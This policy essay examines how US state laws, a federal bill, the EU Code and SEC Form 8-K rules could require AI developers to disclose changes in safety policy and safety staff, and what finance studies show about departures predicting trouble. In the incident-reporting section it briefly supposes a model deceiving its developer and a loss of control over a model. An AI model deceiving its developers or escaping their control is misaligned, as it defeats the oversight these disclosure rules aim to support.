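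Even so, the Code is a poor substitute for a staffing notice. Its five-day deadline runs from when the company confirms an update to its framework, which could be long after the reorganisation. The framework can also describe responsibilities by post or committee without naming anyone, so if a successor had taken over Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's exact job as soon as he left Preparedness, the framework would not have needed to change.

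SB 53, SB 315 and the Code also protect employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, though the RAISE Act does not. A regulator might therefore learn of a harmful change from an employee who chooses to report it.

### New York's disclosure statement

Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must include the company's names and addresses and three contacts, the first of whom answers the office's inquiries. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent.

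None of the listed items is about safety leadership. A company could name three lawyers as its contacts and comply fully without disclosing that its head of safety, its testing lead and the chair of its release panel had all resigned. New York will thus require the company to update its statement if the first of those lawyers leaves, but not if the people who matter more to safety do.

New York's RAISE Act requires companies to renew their filed statements every two years, when ownership changes, and "whenever there is a material change to the information reported" in the last statement. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions only the first two requirements, and the third is easy to miss. The third requirement works like event disclosure, although the act does not specify how many days a company has to make the update. A company that fails to file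 a current statement, or to correct false information in one, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the attorney general's larger fines.

Illinois copied this system, with yearly renewal, and its version also starts in January 2027. Both states charge the large developers for the cost of running it. The fees partly address Kolt and colleagues' worry that regulators will lack the capacity to read what they receive, though they don't guarantee that the state can hire people who understand frontier models.

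### Whether New York could add staffing by regulation

The office has two possible routes to a staffing rule, and neither would need a vote of the legislature.

The simpler option is to change the disclosure form. Under the act, the disclosure statement "shall contain all the information required by the Office", so the office could add a line asking who is responsible for carrying out the safety framework and whom that person reports to. Companies would then have to report a new name or reporting line under the existing update duty, since either would change the information in the statement. Illinois has the same wording, so its emergency management agency could add the same line.

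A company could object that the listed items all concern identity, ownership and contact details. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific items around it, and on that reading "all the information required" would cover only more details of the same kind. But the phrase would add almost nothing if the office could ask only for what the list already contains. A single question about the responsible officer is also close to a question about the responsible contact.

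The other route is the office's power to make regulations. Under the RAISE Act, the office can adopt rules to implement the act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive list of examples includes providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. California and Illinois gave their agencies no comparable power, so a staffing rule in California would need a new statute.

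There are two arguments against extending this power to staffing. The first is that "may consider" is weaker than "may impose", although the general authority to adopt rules in the sentence before it makes up for much of that. The second, more serious argument is that New York courts do not let agencies settle large policy questions that belong to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's limits on indoor smoking, partly because lawmakers had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such limits. A company could argue that the legislature must also decide whether the state should monitor who works at a private laboratory.

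How well that argument works would depend on how much the office asked for. The legislature has already required companies to describe their internal governance and explicitly invited further reporting, so the office would have legislative guidance that the health council largely lacked. A court would probably uphold a rule requiring notice when the person responsible for the framework changes, or when the company moves that responsibility to another team. It would probably strike down a rule requiring notice of every safety researcher's resignation, with the reasons, because that rule would impose a much larger burden and raise employee privacy questions that the act doesn't address.

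The office would also have to decide who could read the answers. The act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from New York's public records law, but it does not list disclosure statements as exempt. The office publishes the names of companies that have filed, but not their contact details. A journalist might obtain the rest of a statement by request, unless one of the general exemptions for privacy or trade secrets applied. Keeping a notice fully confidential would require writing that protection into the law.

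### The FRONTIER Act and the displacement of state law

Congress could make much of this irrelevant. In June 2026, House members circulated a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

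The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows the states on policy changes. It would give a large frontier developer 30 days to publish a justification for a material modification to its framework. The bill defines "large" differently from the states, as having more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Its fines would also be much heavier, at up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a developer that published its justification 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million.

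The bill would also define "material modification" as a significant change to the framework, "including a significant change in the assessment, mitigation, or management of catastrophic risk" carried out under it. The first half of this definition is nearly circular, but the second could be important because it can be read to cover what the company does as well as what it has written down. If a company keeps its framework unchanged but closes the team that carries it out, it has arguably made a significant change in how it manages catastrophic risk. The company would reply that modifying a framework means modifying its text. The bill would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set criteria for which changes count, and those criteria could settle the question.

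The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must address internal governance. A regulation could require each framework to name the senior person responsible, so that replacing that person would also change the framework. But Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", and a company challenging such a regulation would quote that word in court.

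The bill also copies the states' disclosure statement, including the three named contacts. A company would have to renew the statement by the date of any material change to its information, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day. As in New York and Illinois, the contacts need not have a role in safety.

Large developers would face a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, and the requirement uses the same phrase about the designation and empowerment of senior personnel. The federal auditor would have the right to access personnel as well as documents, which would make it easier to find out whether the person in charge has any power. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety work continuously.

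This organisation would report at least every six months. If new information led it to conclude that an earlier finding no longer held, it would also have seven days to send the Under Secretary a further report. For example, if it had judged a company's safeguards adequate partly because the company had a strong testing team, and then learned that the team had gone, it might well have to report within the week. This is the fastest way that any of these texts would bring a change in safety staff to a regulator's attention. However, the organisation would first have to find out about the change, and the bill requires a company to give information on request but not to report a resignation unprompted.

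The FRONTIER Act would go further than state laws on incidents, because it would require a report within 72 hours for any loss of control over a model. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois give 72 hours, but all three count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would very likely qualify under the FRONTIER Act. Under the state definitions, it would probably count only if a model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Better incident reports would somewhat weaken the case for a staffing notice, because they give a regulator direct evidence that something has gone wrong, though only afterwards.

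The bill would also prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting, according to the summary from Trahan's office. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the ban apparently covers existing laws despite the word "new". Laws that apply to businesses generally would remain. A state rule requiring notice when an AI company's safety chief leaves would almost certainly count as transparency about catastrophic risk, and so would such a regulation from the New York office. If the bill passes in this form, supporters of a duty to disclose staffing changes will have to get it from Congress or the Under Secretary.

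That may not happen soon. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. There is no sign that either committee has voted on it since. The transparency bill that senators announced in September is a separate proposal. As of early December 2026, the state laws stand, and no federal law requires a frontier developer to disclose a change in its safety policy or its safety staff.

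### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

One company, OpenAI, already has a notice duty that covers safety governance. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the reorganisation. They let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions, which Delaware set out in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding.

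Under the safety conditions, the nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can order OpenAI to halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend meetings of the for-profit company's board but may not sit on it. On safety and security questions, the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

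Delaware's conditions also require OpenAI to notify the attorney general in advance of significant changes in corporate governance. Removing the safety committee's power to halt a release would surely qualify, and replacing its chair might. The July reorganisation probably would not, since "corporate governance" usually refers to boards, committees and shareholder rights, and the heads of OpenAI's safety teams work several levels below the board. If OpenAI did tell either attorney general about the reorganisation, that is not how the public learned of it.

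This is a useful but limited precedent for a confidential notice. Without a new statute, a leading developer agreed to tell a state official about governance changes before making them, while the state laws and the EU Code all allow notice afterwards. But the two states had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object, and they don't have that leverage over Google or Anthropic. Most of the changes since 2024 have also been at roughly the level where the duty ends, or below it.

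### The instruments compared

The table covers only duties to disclose changes and the audits that examine safety leadership. It leaves out incident reports.

| Instrument | Policy changes | Personnel changes | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | New framework and justification after a material modification | None | Public | 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
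| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Same as California | Only a change of named contact; the office could probably add the person responsible for safety | Public for policy, state office for contacts | 30 days for policy, none stated for contacts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Same as California | Change of named contact; yearly audit examines senior safety staff | Public for policy and redacted audit; state agency for contacts; agency and attorney general also get the redacted audit | 30 days for policy; 30 days after the company receives the audit; none stated for contacts | Same as New York, with the larger fines also covering a missing audit |
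| EU Code of Practice (enforcement since August 2026) | Every framework update, with a changelog | None for individuals; the framework must describe who holds which responsibilities | European AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms the update | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill in committee) | Justification after a material modification | Change of named contact; yearly audit examines senior safety staff | Public for policy and redacted audit; Under Secretary for contacts; Under Secretary and attorney general also get the redacted audit | 30 days for policy; 30 days after the company receives the audit; by the date of the change for contacts | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
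| OpenAI's commitments to Delaware (since October 2025) | Only if the change is a significant one in corporate governance | Probably only at the level of the board and its safety committee | Attorney general | Before the change | No fixed fine |

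## How Form 8-K event disclosure works

For decades, American companies that report to investors have had to disclose certain events as they happen on Form 8-K, a public notice filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Several AI developers now file it, including Anthropic since November 2026. A safety rule could copy much of this system, but the form exists to inform investors, and even at a listed AI company it would usually not cover a change in the head of safety.

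### Who files, and when

A company has to file Form 8-K if its securities trade on a US exchange or if it has sold them in a registered public offering. A private company with more than $10 million in assets must also start reporting once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited" (roughly, rich). Until 2012 the limit was 500 shareholders of any kind. Strauss and colleagues point out that employees paid in shares no longer count towards the limit, and that a fund pooling many people's money counts as one shareholder. AI developers could therefore raise tens of billions of dollars without having to report. Foreign companies that file their annual reports on special forms, as Alibaba does, don't file Form 8-K.

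Form 8-K lists events in numbered items. Some events trigger disclosure automatically, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief financial officer. Others trigger it only if they are material, which in securities law means that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. Automatic triggers are easier to enforce because the company can't argue that the event was too small to matter.

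For most items, a company has four business days to file a Form 8-K, counted from the day after the event. If OpenAI had been under such a rule in July 2026 and Johannes Heidecke had given notice on Monday, July 6, the filing would have been due on Friday, July 10, the day WIRED reported that he was leaving.

Under SEC staff guidance (2017), a resignation triggers disclosure when a person gives notice of a decision to leave. The notice can be oral or conditional, and the company need not have accepted the resignation. Discussing a possible resignation does not trigger disclosure. Because the two can be hard to tell apart, the staff suggest that companies adopt a procedure for giving notice, such as requiring directors to notify the corporate secretary. A disclosure rule for safety staff would need a similar procedure, because a researcher may tell her manager that she is "probably done here"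 weeks before she writes a resignation letter.

When a company files late, the SEC can bring a case for the missing report alone, and Free Writings' *What's the Deal?* (2022) warns that the company may also be liable under securities fraud laws. For many items, a company that files late also loses the use of a short registration form for the next 12 months. That form lets established companies sell new shares and bonds quickly, so losing it could hurt a company that needs a lot of capital much more than a $1 million fine under California's SB 53. An AI regulator can't take away this privilege, but New York's RAISE Act similarly bars large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement.

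### What changed in 2004

Before 2004, Form 8-K covered only eight events, and companies had five business days or 15 calendar days to report them, depending on the event. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress told the SEC to get material changes to the public "on a rapid and current basis". The SEC added ten events and cut the deadline to four business days for nearly all of them. It had proposed two days but chose four after companies objected (Mondaq, *Transactional Securities Update*, 2004). Once it had lengthened the proposed deadline, the SEC also dropped a proposed automatic extension of two business days for late filers, so companies can't extend the four days (FindLaw, *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*).

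In its release adopting the reform, the SEC reported that companies had made about 74 percent of roughly 68,000 earlier filings within four business days of the event, though it had not checked whether the dates they gave were right. So for most filings the new deadline only required what companies were already doing, and the bigger change was that they had to report events that had not been on the list before. The same would probably be true for AI companies, since the known changes in their safety staff have typically become public within a week.

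The SEC expected each company to make about five more filings a year. It estimated that each filing would take about five hours, with outside lawyers doing a quarter of the work at $300 an hour. That comes to less than four hours of staff time and $375 in legal fees per filing. One commenter thought the real burden would be twice as high, and the estimate covers filling in the form more than deciding whether an event belongs on it. But even at ten times the cost, a staffing notice would be trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, so a good argument against requiring one would have to be about something other than paperwork.

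Companies were more worried about events that require quick judgement, such as whether a new contract is material. The SEC responded with a safe harbour, a protection from liability, for seven such items. Failing to report one of them on time is not in itself fraud, and the company can still use the short registration form if it files the overdue report first. The protection lasts only until the company's next periodic report is due, and it doesn't cover false statements in a filing. It also doesn't cover failure to report a senior officer's departure, presumably because a company should know when one has left.

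A safety rule could follow the same division. A company that failed to report a named officer's departure would face the full penalty, while one that misjudged in good faith whether a reorganisation was "material" would have until its next regular report to correct the mistake.

### What researchers have found

*The New Form 8-K Disclosures* (Lerman and Livnat, 2010) found unusual trading volume and price swings around filings for every item on the expanded list, old and new. For some items, prices kept drifting after the filing, which suggests that investors needed time to work out what the event meant. Quarterly and annual reports did not become less informative, although the researchers had expected them to once companies disclosed so much early, possibly because investors use the later reports to interpret the earlier events. Readers of safety notices would probably also need later reports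 for context, since a notice that three evaluators have left means little to someone who doesn't know how many remain.

McMullin, Miller and Twedt (2019) studied the same reform and linked more frequent filing to share prices reflecting new information sooner. Share prices are a convenient measure because thousands of traders have money at stake and react within minutes. There is no comparable measure of how regulators respond to safety notices, so these results show that event reports can carry information, but not that officials would act on it.

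The deadline also gives insiders a chance to trade before the public learns of an event. In *The 8-K Trading Gap* (2015), Cohen, Jackson and Mitts looked at more than 15,000 filings where insiders had traded between the event and its disclosure. The insiders earned abnormal returns (gains that the general movement of the market does not explain) of about 0.4 percent on average. That is small per trade, but the average should have been zero if they had no advantage. At a listed AI company, staff who know that the head of testing has resigned could have a similar advantage for four days, if investors care about the resignation.

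Companies also choose when to file within the deadline. Niessner (2015) and Segal and Segal (2016) both found that companies tend to file bad news when investors are paying less attention, such as after trading closes for the day. On the morning it releases a new model, an AI company could likewise file notice that it has closed a safety team. A shorter deadline would leave less room for this. Another option is to require companies to file the notice before any release planned within the same week, which would also give the regulator a chance to ask questions before the model is released.

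### Departing directors and officers

Item 5.02 is the part of Form 8-K closest to a safety staffing rule. It covers directors, the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and the "named executive officers", whose pay the company has to publish. When one of these people leaves, the company must disclose the departure and its date.

A company has to give reasons for a departure only if a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. The company must then describe the disagreement and attach any letter the director has written about it. The director can see the company's account and reply in a letter, which the company must also file. Before 2004, a company had to disclose the disagreement only if the director had asked it to in writing. Officers who leave over a disagreement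 have none of these rights.

In 2006, a Hewlett-Packard director resigned in protest at how the company was investigating leaks from its board. Hewlett-Packard reported the resignation without the reason because it had concluded that his quarrel was with the chair, not the company. The SEC disagreed, brought a case under this rule, and in 2007 ordered the company to comply in future. Under staff guidance reproduced by PwC, a dispute over a company's policy on unauthorised disclosures, and over a related decision to ask a director to resign, now counts as one about "operations, policies or practices". An AI company could similarly call a dispute over a launch date a clash of personalities. A safety rule that requires companies to give reasons should therefore define a disagreement by its subject, such as testing, safeguards or release decisions, regardless of who it was with.

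Companies can follow the rule and still reveal very little. Some early filings after the reform recorded only that a director had resigned by letter, and left out the letter. Directors sometimes don't explain in their letters why they are leaving, and the rule doesn't require them to.

The SEC staff's answers are more helpful on reassignments, which have taken longest to become known at AI companies. If a company takes away its operating chief's duties but lets him keep his title and job, the staff count this as a termination that the company must report. If a finance chief hands over her duties temporarily, the company must report that too, and report again when she returns. A safety rule with this definition would have covered Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Dylan Scandinaro, who all stopped leading OpenAI's Preparedness team while still working for the company.

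Companies may delay reporting a new officer's appointment until they announce it publicly, but they can't delay reporting the previous officer's departure. The same rule is sensible for safety posts, because a company may need months to hire a successor and the regulator should know in the meantime that the post is vacant.

### Departing auditors

Item 4.01 requires much more disclosure about the departing party's concerns. When a company changes its auditor, the outside firm that checks its accounts, it must report whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. It must also describe any disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit during the previous two years, including settled ones, that were serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned them in its report if they had not been resolved. The company must also disclose any warning from the auditor that it could no longer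 rely on management's statements.

The company then shows its account to the former auditor and asks for a letter. According to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*, the auditor must state whether it agrees and, if not, what it thinks is wrong and why. The company must file this letter publicly, normally within ten business days. It must also report the change of auditor on Form 8-K itself, although it can report most other events in a quarterly report due that week.

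This would have helped in the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI would have described the change, and Scandinaro would have had ten days to confirm or correct it. The public would have had two signed accounts instead of an anonymous source's claim and a spokesperson's denial.

British law goes further than the American rule, under which a departing auditor comments on the company's account of the departure. Under the Companies Act 2006, an auditor who leaves a listed company, bank or insurer must always give the company a written statement of its reasons, and failing to do so is a criminal offence. The company has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it. The court can do so if the auditor is using the statement to get "needless publicity for defamatory matter". Otherwise the auditor also sends it to the public register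 of companies.

But an audit firm has its own lawyers, many other clients and a professional duty to be independent, while a safety researcher may have unvested shares in the company, be bound by a confidentiality agreement and need a good reference. Forcing her to state her reasons could hurt her, and she might write something bland to protect herself. Exit statements should therefore be voluntary for safety staff, who should have the right to see and correct the company's account, as a director does under Item 5.02. If the statements become public, the British court procedure is worth copying because it gives the company a remedy for false accusations without letting it block accurate statements.

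### Waivers from the code of ethics

Item 5.05 requires companies to report changes to the code of ethics that binds their chief executive and their senior finance and accounting officers. It also covers waivers, which let one of these officers depart from the code. Enron's board granted such a waiver so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with the company, and these partnerships later helped bring Enron down.

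A waiver can also be implicit. If an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company does not act within a reasonable time, the company has to report this as a waiver. Companies don't have to report technical or administrative changes to the code. They can post the notice on their own website instead of filing it, as MDF Law's *How to Read and Understand a SEC Form 8-K as a Shareholder* explains, so compliance costs very little.

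The state AI laws have no equivalent. A developer that launches a model before completing the tests promised in its safety framework, without changing the framework, has broken the law but has no duty to announce it. A rule modelled on Item 5.05 would require notice of each exception, including those nobody formally approved. This may be the form's most useful idea for a safety rule, because an exception is much better evidence of weakening standards than a resignation. Companies would also be more reluctant to file this notice than any other, because they would be admitting a breach.

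### Cyber incidents

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC added in 2023, requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company could gain time by postponing that decision, so the rule also requires it to decide without unreasonable delay. A rule on reorganisations would face the same difficulty if it applied only to "material" ones.

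SEC staff guidance closes some other loopholes. A company that pays a ransom and gets its data back still has to report a material attack. Several small, related incidents can be material together even if none is material alone. Departures from a safety team can add up in the same way. If a company loses one evaluator in March, two in May and three in June, no single exit looks important, but by July it may have nobody left who knows how to run the biology tests. A safety rule could count departures over a rolling period, for instance by requiring notice when a team has lost a third of its members within six months.

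According to the same guidance, a company can delay its report only if the US Attorney General finds that publishing it would seriously endanger the public or the country's security. The delay lasts for a set period, initially up to 30 days, and requesting one does not extend the filing deadline. This rule is a good model for safety notices, since some could reveal that a company currently has no one guarding against a particular danger.

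The first filings under Item 1.05 were less informative than the SEC had hoped. In January 2024 Microsoft used it to report that Russian state-backed hackers had read some of its executives' emails, but said that the attack had not had a material impact and that it had not yet determined whether it would. Other companies also used the item for incidents they did not consider material. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events, because he worried that investors would no longer be able to tell which attacks mattered. Strauss and colleagues are more positive, and argue that companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable way. Both views can be right. The early filings suggest that companies facing a vague trigger and a short deadline will often report too much,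 and an AI regulator with a small staff would have to sort through those reports.

### Which AI developers file today

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been filing 8-Ks for years. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June. Anthropic filed its registration documents on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq in November under the symbol ANT (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

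OpenAI is the main exception. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering, but said it had not decided on timing and "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It has not yet listed, and a confidential filing creates no duty to file Form 8-K, so the company with the most known changes in its safety staff still does not have to file the form.

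Anthropic's listing makes one part of its safety governance more visible to outsiders than it was a few months ago. An outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If a director elected by the Trust resigned because Anthropic had released a model over her objections, Item 5.02 would now require the company to disclose the disagreement within four business days. But Item 5.02 would not apply if a trustee resigned, because the trustees are not directors.

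Shareholders would also have limited power to respond. The founders' company holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Other investors who disliked a filing could sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote the founders.

### Why the head of safety falls outside Item 5.02

A head of safety is not usually a director or one of the officers that Item 5.02 lists by title, so the item would usually cover them only if they were a named executive officer. Named executive officers are normally the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers. An executive officer runs a principal part of the business or makes policy for the whole company. A head of safety who reports to a research chief may not meet this definition, and one who does would still have to be among those three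 best-paid officers.

The result depends on pay, which makes no sense for safety. A large grant of shares could put a company's head of safety on the list one year, and she could drop off when a newly hired sales chief received a larger one, even if her influence over releases had not changed.

The rule covers even less at developers owned by larger companies. SEC staff apply most Form 8-K items to a company's subsidiaries, but apply the one on changes in directors and principal officers only to the parent. So Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, would not have to report the departure of DeepMind's head of safety unless that person also counted as a senior officer of Alphabet. Alphabet was already listed when Alex Turner and Josh Engels resigned from Google DeepMind, but Item 5.02 covered neither departure. If every developer had been listed, perhaps only Ilya Sutskever's exit would have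 qualified among the fifteen cases known since 2024, because as OpenAI's chief scientist he might have been one of its best-paid executive officers.

Closing a team would rarely qualify under another item either. Item 2.05 covers plans to shut down an activity or lay off staff, but only if the costs are material. When OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, it moved seven people to other jobs, which would have cost almost nothing. Under the staff guidance on this item, a company need not report planned layoffs until it has told the affected employees. A safety rule should allow the same delay, so that nobody learns from a government website that their team has been closed.

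A listed company can report a safety departure voluntarily under Item 8.01, which has no deadline. American law does not generally require companies to disclose everything investors would find important, though what they do disclose must not be misleading. Senior officers, however, must report their trades in company shares. A form filed with the SEC (2026) records that Anthropic's finance chief sold 830,000 shares on 27 November for about $75 million. Anthropic probably would not have had to file anything if the person in charge of its dangerous-capability tests had resigned that day.

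### Proposals for an AI item

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on the one for cyber incidents. They also propose a permanent section in annual reports on how companies govern AI and manage its risks. Their examples of a reportable incident include systematic model failures, major outages and the loss of access to another company's essential model. None of these examples concerns staff, although the annual section could cover who is responsible for safety.

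The researchers' main evidence is 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all of these concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results. The researchers see this as a gap in disclosure, and they are probably right. But the form has specific items for deals and results and none for AI failures, so companies mostly reported what the form required. This is a good argument for adding an item on AI failures, but weaker evidence that companies were hiding something.

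A harder problem with using SEC disclosure for safety is that it defines materiality by what matters to investors. California's SB 53 counts $1 billion of property damage from a single incident as a catastrophe. O'Brien reports that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June 2026, so damage on that scale would be about 0.1 percent of its value. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost the company much more, and investors would care about those losses, but most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. A change that slightly raises the chance of such an incident could therefore matter a great deal to the public while barely affecting the share price. An AI law can avoid this problem by copying the form's deadlines and other definitions but defining materiality by the risk to the public.

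The SEC is also unlikely to add such an item soon. Its chair, Paul Atkins, wants disclosure to "stick to business" and to cover what a reasonable investor would care about. In September 2025 President Trump proposed that companies report every six months instead of every quarter. That would make event reports more important, because investors would wait longer for the next regular report. It would also weaken enforcement for the items that require quick judgement, which now include cyber incidents. For those items, the safe harbour from fraud claims over a failure to report lasts until the next periodic report is due, so it could last up to about three months longer than it does today.

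## What departures have been shown to predict

The best-documented evidence on whether departures warn of trouble comes from studies in finance. American companies have reported thousands of departures, and their later lawsuits, accounting corrections and share prices are public. In these studies, a departure alone is weak evidence of trouble. An unexpected departure is slightly stronger evidence, and one where the person states a disagreement with the company is probably much stronger, though such statements are rare.

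### How an event study works

Many of the studies are event studies, which measure how a share price responds to news. Share prices move every day for unrelated reasons, so the researcher first estimates what the share would have done without the news. The usual method is the market model:

expected return = a + b × market return

Here b is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is its average daily gain or loss when the market is flat. The researcher estimates both from a period before the event. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a is zero, b is 1.2, and the market rises 1 percent on the day a director resigns. The expected return is 1.2 percent, so if the share falls 0.5 percent, the abnormal return is −1.7 percent.

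A fall in share price after a departure can be very misleading if it isn't adjusted for movements in the whole market. Harley-Davidson's shares fell by about 11 percent when a director resigned with a critical letter in April 2025, according to Lopez in *Cracks in the Boardroom*. But new US tariffs were moving the whole market by several percent on some days that month, so the letter may explain only part of the fall.

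A single abnormal return is still mostly noise, so researchers average over hundreds of events and discard those that coincide with other news, which shrinks the sample quickly. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) started with 3,475 director departures from 2005 onwards but could match only 1,931 to a database of Form 8-K filings. Removing departures close to other company news left 724, and removing those during the financial crisis left 361.

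Fahlenbrach and colleagues explain that companies had either announced the unmatched departures in their yearly proxy statements, which they send to shareholders before a vote, or had not filed the required form. So even a well-established rule with a four-day deadline may leave many departures without prompt notice.

The result also reflects only how investors, on average, expect a departure to affect the value of their shares, and it combines two effects that a regulator would want to separate. A resignation can lower the share price by revealing a problem investors didn't know about, and raise it by making them expect a better successor. If the two effects cancel out, the abnormal return is zero even though the news was important. Studies that follow companies for a year or more and record what went wrong are more useful for a disclosure rule, since they don't depend on investors having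 guessed correctly.

### Chief executives

Early findings conflict on how a change of chief executive affects the share price. In 1988 Warner, Watts and Wruck found that companies with poor share returns were more likely to replace their chief executive, president or chair, but that the announcement hardly moved the price. Other researchers found clear rises, and at least one study found falls. In *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002) summarise this literature and add a much larger sample of 1,344 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1971 and 1994.

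The average abnormal return was about +0.34 percent over two days, so investors regarded the change as mildly good news. They seem to have been right. Profitability had fallen before the change. Over the following years, average profitability fell slightly in absolute terms but rose by 0.9 percentage points relative to similar companies. The comparison matters because companies that have had a bad year tend to recover anyway. Share prices also rose more at the companies whose profits later improved most.

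A chief executive's exit was thus mainly a sign that trouble had already happened, and often that the board was dealing with it. The same could be true of a head of safety. A notice of the departure will look the same whether the company replaced someone who ran weak tests with someone who runs strict ones, or pushed out someone who ran strict tests.

The study also shows how hard it is for outsiders to sort departures by cause. Huson and colleagues tried to separate forced exits from voluntary ones, but companies rarely admit to firing anyone. They provisionally counted an exit as forced if the person was under 60 and the Wall Street Journal had not reported a death, an illness or another job. They then searched the press for evidence that this classification was wrong, and in the end classified 16 percent of exits as forced. These were all large companies with a newspaper report on each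 succession, whereas most safety staff get no coverage when they leave.

### Independent directors

Independent directors sit on a company's board but don't work for the company. They resemble safety staff more than chief executives do, because they see confidential information, have a professional reputation to protect and can usually find another position. If they expect a scandal, they have a reason to leave before it breaks.

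Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 7,154 departures at about 2,300 American companies between 1999 and 2010, checking whether any of four bad events followed within 12 months: a correction of past accounts because of irregularities, a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, a takeover that investors strongly disliked, or an extreme monthly fall in the share price. In an average year, 18.8 percent of companies had at least one of these events.

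All departures combined did not predict these events. Most were easy to foresee, since the typical departing director was about 70 and many boards have a retirement age. The researchers then looked separately at surprise departures. For their better measures, they estimated the chance that a director would stay another year, using the director's age, other jobs and attendance record, and in one version the company's recent performance. A departure counted as a surprise if this chance had been above 75 percent. About 30 percent of departures qualified.

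Surprise departures predicted trouble, but only slightly. They raised the probability of a bad event by just over 3 percentage points, to about 22 percent. The probability of a lawsuit rose by 0.9 points from a base of 3.8 percent, and the probability of accounting irregularities rose by 0.4 points from 1.6 percent. Over the next year, shareholders in companies with a surprise departure also earned about 0.3 to 0.5 percent less per month than shareholders in companies with no departure.

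These increases are proportionally substantial, and an investor with a thousand shareholdings could profit from them. They are much less useful to an official deciding which company to investigate. If she opened an inquiry after every surprise departure, about 78 in 100 inquiries would be into companies that had no bad event that year, compared with about 81 in 100 if she chose companies at random.

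Investors reacted differently to surprise and expected departures. In the 361 cases without other news, the average abnormal return was between −0.4 and −0.7 percent for departures classed as surprises on the better measures, and close to zero for expected ones. But the continued poor returns over the following year suggest that investors underestimated how bad the news was.

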